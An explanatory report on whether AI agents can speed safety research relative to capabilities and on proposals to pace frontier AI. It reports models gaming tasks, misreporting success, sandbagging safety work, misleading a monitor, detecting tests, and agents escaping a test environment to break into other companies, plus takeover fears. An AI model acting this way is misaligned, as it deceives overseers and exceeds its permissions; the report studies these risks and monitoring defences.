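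Higher output also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. METR's November assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amdahl's law would predict a gap between output and progress, because a team that writes code four times as fast still has to wait for training runs. Anthropic also found that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

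Agents do best when the goal is fixed and a program can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In one task on a public Vals AI leaderboard, an agent has 24 hours and one chip to compress a body of data as much as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 came within 1% of the reference program's result.

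Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to improve how a model learns after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method, apparently copied from older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

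Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still did not fully solve the task, so agents still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they know it.

These results suggest that neither field can yet hand over all its research to AI agents, but that agents may be able to do a larger share of capabilities work than of safety work. The table uses Amdahl's law to show how much that share affects the overall speedup.

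| Share of the work agents can do | Overall speed if agents are 10 times faster | Overall speed if the agents' part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the easier version of the hypothetical race, the safety field needed five years and the capabilities field needed ten. If agents work ten times faster than people and can do half of safety research but 80% of capabilities research, the safety field finishes after 2.75 years and the capabilities field after 2.8, so the safety field's lead shrinks from five years to 18 days. If agents could do 80% of the work in both fields, the lead would still be 1.4 years.

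There is also a good argument that automation could help safety more than capabilities. The safety field is short of experienced people, whom agents can partly replace, while capabilities research depends heavily on computing power, which agents consume. If computing power already limits what capabilities researchers can do, extra labor is worth less to them. The argument probably holds for safety experiments as small and cheap as those in August. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. At present, capabilities research seems likely to gain more, though nobody can compare the two directly because there is no agreed measure of safety output.

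### Safety work without a score

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith used the term "number-go-up" for tasks in which success means raising a number, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks. Someone still has to decide which numbers are worth raising, but researchers can delegate the tasks even to an agent they do not trust, because they can measure the result themselves.

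Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the alignment work that AI agents might take over into three types. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has defined the goal. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to become automated along with capabilities research, because the two need nearly the same abilities. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress.

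Designing a good safety test therefore belongs with conceptual research, although the same people often design tests and run the experiments. Recent evidence suggests that models are still poor at designing such tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of what AI models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though they were improving rapidly at coding.

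Models' research judgment may be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

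The hardest judgment is whether a new, more capable system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next and helps people estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. A capabilities researcher can train a model and test whether it improved, but a safety researcher cannot give a possibly dangerous model the means to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does. The safety researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the new one.

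People also make mistakes in such judgments, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make strange mistakes. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might use a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. An experienced reviewer might not look for that, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it.

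Models already misreport their work when a task is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents doing sloppy work and overselling it, especially on tasks that are hard to check. These faults matter less when a program measures the result, but a safety assessment may consist largely of arguments.

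A large amount of evidence can also be misleading if it all depends on the same assumption. In an invented example, suppose people start with a 50% estimate that a new model is scheming, and agents then produce ten reassuring studies. Each study was certain to be reassuring if the model was safe, and had a 50% chance of being reassuring if it was scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then 9%, and a thousand more studies with that assumption would hardly reduce it.

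Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. First, developers could train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, though it is difficult to find out whether it has. Second, people could break a difficult judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it, and check the pieces. Existing versions of this method do not show how to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

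Researchers could test both remedies on questions that experts can answer but non-experts cannot. If a remedy helped non-experts answer correctly, it might also help experts supervise systems that know more than they do. Anthropic similarly hopes that better ways for weak models to train strong ones will help developers train agents to judge work that has no score.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, argues for a large public benchmark of safety research tasks. AI companies improve their models on capabilities research partly because they can measure it, and a popular safety benchmark might make them compete to build the best safety assistant. The benchmark would also show researchers which tasks they could delegate to which models. frmsaul acknowledges that work on it could also advance capabilities, but expects the effect to be small compared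 with the money and talent already in that field.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, a benchmark of tasks that are easy to score would mostly speed up something that will happen anyway. Cotton-Barratt would rather people build benchmarks for conceptual research and specify better things for agents doing empirical research to measure. Those benchmarks would be more valuable but much harder to build, because their designers would need some way to recognize good conceptual work. A benchmark of easy-to-score tasks is still useful if it frees human researchers to work on that problem.

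### Whether agents remove the need for serial time

Soares based his 25-year minimum for alignment on how slowly people had developed deep ideas in mathematics and physics. AI systems have since done some mathematics far faster. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years. Either the work was easier to divide than the history of mathematics suggests, or the agents went through its sequential steps very quickly, and both possibilities are good news for the safety field.

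But some of the sequence may have come before those 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. Human help is sometimes less obvious. Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis began when an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt it and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives this example but warns that such general prompts can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the solution.

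Mathematics also differs from most safety research because a computer program can check every step of a formal proof, so thousands of agents can build on one another's results without trusting them. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly, while nobody has stated the alignment problem as precisely. If an agent claims that a monitoring method will still work on a much more capable model, a program usually has no proof to check, and the real test has to wait until somebody builds the model.

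How much time AI agents save depends on how much of the serial work is thinking and how much is waiting. Suppose a safe plan needs three years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, new models and human review. If agents think 20 times as fast as people, the plan takes about 14 months instead of four years. If one year is thinking and three are waiting, it still takes a little over three years.

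In the August experiment, training took only 30 minutes, so five agents could try about 150 methods in two days and learn from one another's results. If each trial had taken three days, the same agents would have needed 90 days. A larger group could have run more trials at once, but each trial would then have drawn on fewer earlier results. AI agents can probably remove much of the serial time spent thinking, especially where a program can check the reasoning, but they cannot remove the time spent waiting for slow experiments.

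### Misaligned researchers

Bowkis and colleagues show that automated safety research could go wrong even without sabotage. A misaligned agent could also do poor safety work deliberately. frmsaul notes that OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming on safety research tasks. An agent that did this undetected could make a good method look useless or a weak safeguard look strong, and people might then rely on those results when deciding whether to build the next system.

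The August experiment gives some idea of how well monitoring works today. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating, and none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to state its intentions in its reasoning.

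After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Transformer reported that newer models write down less of their reasoning and that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend. Astra also detects when it is being tested, which makes its good behavior in tests less reassuring.

OpenAI replies that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but a model that hid its misbehavior better would also be flagged less often.

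Developers have better defenses against sabotage when a task has a score. They can keep the final test secret and measure the result themselves, as Chen and colleagues did, so a saboteur would struggle to make a bad method look good. An agent that withholds a good method is harder to detect. A safety research benchmark might help, as frmsaul suggests, because a model that did surprisingly badly on safety tasks would arouse suspicion. Neither defense works as well for conceptual research, where people do not know what a good result would look like.

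### Whether the help comes soon enough

Agents able to do the hardest safety research may also be able, or nearly able, to build dangerous systems. If so, the period in which agents are very useful but not yet dangerous could be short. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's November assessment puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that recent acceleration will continue, but the poor results on inventing methods and designing evaluations give some reason to doubt that.

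If AI agents had six months to do safety research at ten times today's pace, they would complete what would now take five years. That would be enough for a plan that was nearly ready, but not for one that still needed 15 years of research. If people had to spend three of the six months checking the agents' final conclusions, the agents could complete only two and a half years' worth.

The main reply to this worry is that agents can help before they can do everything. They can already improve models on known failures, and each task they take over leaves people more time for conceptual work. People can also prepare for better agents. Cotton-Barratt argues that if empirical research becomes automated first, it becomes more important to decide now what those agents should measure. With good tests ready, researchers could use all six months in the example instead of spending the first part designing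 tests.

A plan also does not have to cover every future system at once if the field reaches "alignment escape velocity", with each generation of agents helping to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is modest early evidence for this approach, although the two models were close in ability and measurements of the failures already existed. The approach fails if capabilities advance so far in one step that the older agents and their human supervisors can no longer judge the new model.

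## Slowing capabilities work, and what the extra time buys

A safety field that cannot grow fast enough may still finish in time if the dangerous system arrives later. Delay also gives the field time for work that has to happen in sequence, which hiring more people cannot speed up. In the earlier example of a safe plan of unknown difficulty, doubling the time available helped more than doubling the staff, even though none of the work had to happen in sequence.

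Christiano thought the overall speed of AI progress mattered little to alignment, but he was discussing a change that would affect safety and capabilities research equally. Pacing, by contrast, means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities, by law or agreement, while safety research continues. Carlsmith's basic argument for it, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next generation of AI systems will not destroy humanity. Automated alignment research shortens the time they need, but they still need some.

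### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

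A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about how close the danger was could all sign it.

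In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatory list on the day of publication. The copy has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and almost half worked at Anthropic. The blogger Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the 4,500 the Financial Times had reported. With the Financial Times figure, OpenAI's share would be 7.8%.

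Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. In his view, "emerging risks" could mean either the recent break-ins or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and right because it let more people sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He said AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

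Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even an extra year or two and they spent it on alignment.

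Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Outside access makes a promise to slow down easier to verify, but it does not itself slow capabilities work. By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI and other companies had made commitments too, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

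### Four ways to slow down

Neither the employees nor Amodei said how much slower development should be. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four rules the US government could impose on American companies.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Leaves no computing power for safety research |
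| Computing floors | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Adds most of the time while systems are still less capable |
| Model lag | Companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research | Auditors have to recognize when a model is doing AI research |
| Risk cap | Each company causes less than a 1% existential risk per month | Depends on assessors' judgment, which companies will try to influence |

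The group sees the pause as a stopgap because it is simple enough to impose almost immediately. The government would then choose either the floors or the model lag, and move to the risk cap once there were competent assessors.

The floors would leave 5% of computing power for capabilities research. A company might evade them by having a customer use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back. The group would therefore also ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations.

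The model lag would slow research most when progress is fastest, because that is when a nine-month-old model is furthest behind the newest ones. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals.

The group likes the risk cap best because it limits the danger directly. A company could move faster if it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to use slower but safer methods. But 1% a month is a very high risk. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. A monthly cap can therefore permit more total risk if development takes longer, unless companies stay well below it.

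Other proposals are stricter or looser. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous capability advances worldwide until development can proceed safely, while people keep using current AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would set risk thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. The government would wait until research crossed a threshold before encouraging companies to move resources from it into safety work or wider use of existing AI.

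### Telling safety research from capabilities research

A rule that limits capabilities research but protects safety research has to distinguish the two. This can be hard, as with RLHF, which made GPT-3 both better behaved and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to distinguish them badly, because companies know far more about their own research than regulators do, and most projects will probably involve both kinds of work.

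A publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from counting capabilities research toward the 25% safety floor. Computing power would count only if the company published the results and the code, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's architecture. A company that used this computing power for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, not decide what kind of work it was. The group would start the floor at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it if the arrangement worked.

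But a company might keep its best models and code out of published experiments, which would make the safety results less relevant to its most advanced systems. Publishing capabilities research also stops a company from profiting from it, but the research still advances capabilities. For example, other companies could use OpenAI's RLHF method after OpenAI published it. The AI Futures Project accounts for this by assuming that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them directly. That would double the effective capabilities allocation, from 5% to 10%. Companies in countries that were not slowing down could also use the published results.

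In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield tried to define capabilities work in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted a definition simple enough for experts to agree on most cases. Reducing the activities it covered also had to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabeled their projects to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions, but would leave no computing power protected for safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities and count doubtful ones as capabilities work. They ignore activities that use little computing power.

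*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, likewise counts any computing that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Under the August proposal, a company could use its safety allocation to develop a method like RLHF, as long as it published the work. Larsen and Dean's definition would make the same project compete with ordinary capabilities research for a limited allocation. This definition is harder to abuse, but it also makes it harder to get computing for some valuable safety research.

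Both approaches require someone to know how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could break almost any pacing rule on chips that nobody monitors. Larsen and Dean would have companies log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

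Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

A cap set at a fixed percentage of a company's computing power allows more capabilities research as the company adds chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% leaves researchers with less than a quarter of the original amount. But if the company's total computing power doubles every six months, they regain the original amount in about 12 and a half months. To keep gaining time, the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

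### What a year could buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses a mathematical model to estimate how much safer such a delay might make AI development. It uses the same scenario as Gan's model of racing companies, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The hazard rate, or monthly chance of catastrophe, is:

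hazard = (*h* + *k* · *v*) · e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from having the current model in use, *k* is the danger added by each unit of new capability, and *v* is how fast capability grows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Safety knowledge gained from one model also protects people from later models.

In this model, slowing down reduces risk mainly by giving *S* more time to grow. It does not reduce the total danger from *k*, because the company eventually makes the same capability gains, and it increases the total danger from *h*, because each AI model stays at the frontier for longer.

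The speed of safety research depends on *s*, the share of computing power that the company gives it:

relative learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(*s* / 0.05)

When a company devotes the usual 5% of its computing power to safety, its speed of learning about safety is defined as 1. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, because people also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. If the company moves from 5% to 100%, it uses 20 times as much computing power for safety but learns only 2.74 times as fast.

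In the model, a regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. It also promises that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With the usual 5% of computing power on safety, each halving takes eight months and the whole reduction almost four years. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, but a company that used all its computing power for safety would never build the more capable model.

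Gan's solution is for the company to use all its computing power on safety research for the first 12 months and make no capability gains. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and continue safety research with the other 87.5%. It finishes a year late, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%.

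The 8% risk assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's central case. If it were any less productive, this plan would not stay under the ceiling. In the central case, the plan leaves a 2% risk. The 75% risk at full speed also comes from the central case, and it would be higher if safety research were less productive.

The plan would be hard to carry out because customers would get nothing for two and a half years, and few companies could go that long without revenue. If safety research is as productive as in the central case, a version with a shorter interruption to service also leaves an 8% risk, which is under the same ceiling. The company works only on safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its computing power to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half the value of the first two years' services but only 4.1% of the value over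 five years.

These results, like those of the racing model, are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave the rival's one-year delay, the 18 months and the 75% only as examples. Other forecasters put the danger much lower. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance. The learning formula, and so the figure of 2.74, rests on Gan's own assumptions. If all learning depended on computing power and grew with its square root, moving to 100% would speed learning up 4.5 times, and the 17.2 months would fall to 10.5.

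The model also doesn't include researchers. Twenty times as many chips might help much less than Gan assumes if the company did not have enough people, or good enough AI agents, to design experiments and check the results.

### The number nobody has measured

Gan had no measurement of how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so he worked backward from another example by the AI Futures Project. The group had guessed that capping each company's risk could lower the total risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5% share. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Because the model starts from a guess that a year of delay is valuable, its results aren't evidence that it is.

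The table shows how much the result depends on that guess. It applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause at the start, after which the company follows its original path. The risk without a pause is 75% in every case.

| Computing power for safety during the pause | Central productivity | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all for customers) | 57% | 66% | 71% |
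| 5%, as usual | 40% | 57% | 66% |
| 55%, including all that capabilities research had used | 15% | 37% | 55% |
| 100% | 9% | 29% | 50% |

A pause in which companies only serve customers achieves little, even if safety research is productive. This is a serious weakness of the AI Futures Project's simplest rule and a reason to replace it quickly. But if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, even a year in which companies do only safety research leaves a 50% risk.

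If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capabilities work can raise the chance of catastrophe, because people spend longer living with dangerous systems. Gan finds that in that case computing floors would raise it by 5.4 percentage points and a model lag by 16.8.

If productivity is below 0.57 of its central value, the regulator also cannot keep both promises, Gan's ceiling and the 12-month deadline, under any rule. Keeping the ceiling would then require a delay of about 25 months at half the central productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

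The earlier model, which treats the difficulty of finding a safe plan as unknown, gives much less hopeful results. If a dangerous system is three years away, one extra year raises the chance of a safe plan from 12% to 15%, and two raise it to 17%. In that model, all the work is useless until the plan is complete, which might take hundreds of thousands of researcher-years. Gan assumes instead that every month of research removes a fixed percentage of the danger. That assumption fits safety work made up of many partial safeguards, such as better monitors and tests, but fits poorly if the remaining danger comes from one deep unsolved problem.

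Amodei has reason to expect high productivity, since today's models are much better subjects for safety research than those of 2023. The automated researchers Anthropic tested in August are also encouraging, because they made large improvements on known failures within days. But nobody knows how much a better score on, for example, a sycophancy test lowers the chance of losing control of AI.

Productivity also affects when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. An early pause is better in Gan's central case because the knowledge it produces protects people for longer and the models in use during the pause are less dangerous. By month 16 of the 18, the usual amount of safety research no longer makes up for the danger of waiting another month.

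Gan finds a clear advantage in waiting to pause only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings lose much of their value. If productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. Even then, waiting reduces the risk only from 30% to 27%.

### Rivals and agreements

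Many opponents of pacing argue that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

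These replies support slowing down for about a year, not indefinitely. A rule that makes American companies safer can also make the world more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. In the model, a risk cap or a model lag lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does. Both rules slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own. Computing floors spread the delay more evenly. So the AI Futures Project's favorite rule for reducing American risk may be a poor choice if China does not slow down too.

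An agreement between the two countries could gain more time, but Gan finds that it would become harder to maintain. Because both countries keep adding chips during a pause, a follower that secretly resumed research could catch up with the leader faster as the pause went on. It would need 12 months at the start but only 5.74 months two years later, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. The countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months.

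Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to 31.8 months. If both countries verifiably carried out safety research during the pause, it would last 25.5 months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement, includes a five-year pause, much longer than either. Gan's numbers depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but any agreement that did not limit chip stocks would weaken as those stocks grew. If the agreement collapsed, the accumulated chips could also make AI progress very fast afterwards.

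In the United States, an agreement among companies could violate antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. A company can also admit evaluators or publish how it uses its chips without its rivals' consent.

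### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would save many lives each year, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. Gan's estimates of lost services do not include these deaths, since they measure only the value customers get from using AI.

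Whether slowing capabilities work is worthwhile depends mainly on how much danger the delay removes. A one-year delay is easy to justify if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, but not if it lowers it by a tenth of a point. People who think the danger is small, or that safety research is unproductive, therefore have good reason to oppose a delay.

Pacing does not have to take existing AI away from anyone. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing power out of capabilities research raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. People would have more access to current systems but wait longer for better ones. This might bring some benefits sooner where current models already work well.

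Other critics worry mainly about how governments would carry out a slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a mistake. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which would let governments adjust the speed as circumstances change, but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon and fears that without better preparation they will choose a flawed version.

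### US and Chinese policy at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, American policy gives the government some influence over when companies release models, but much less over how fast they develop them. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. But delaying a model's release does not stop a company from using it internally to build the next one, the process that most worries supporters of pacing.

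President Donald Trump has resisted stronger rules. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

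California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws that make large developers publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents, though these laws do not limit the speed of development. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. The public might support this. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

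China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These are signs of concern about the same danger, but safety standards don't commit China to slowing down. China is also still trying to close the gap with American companies. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States.
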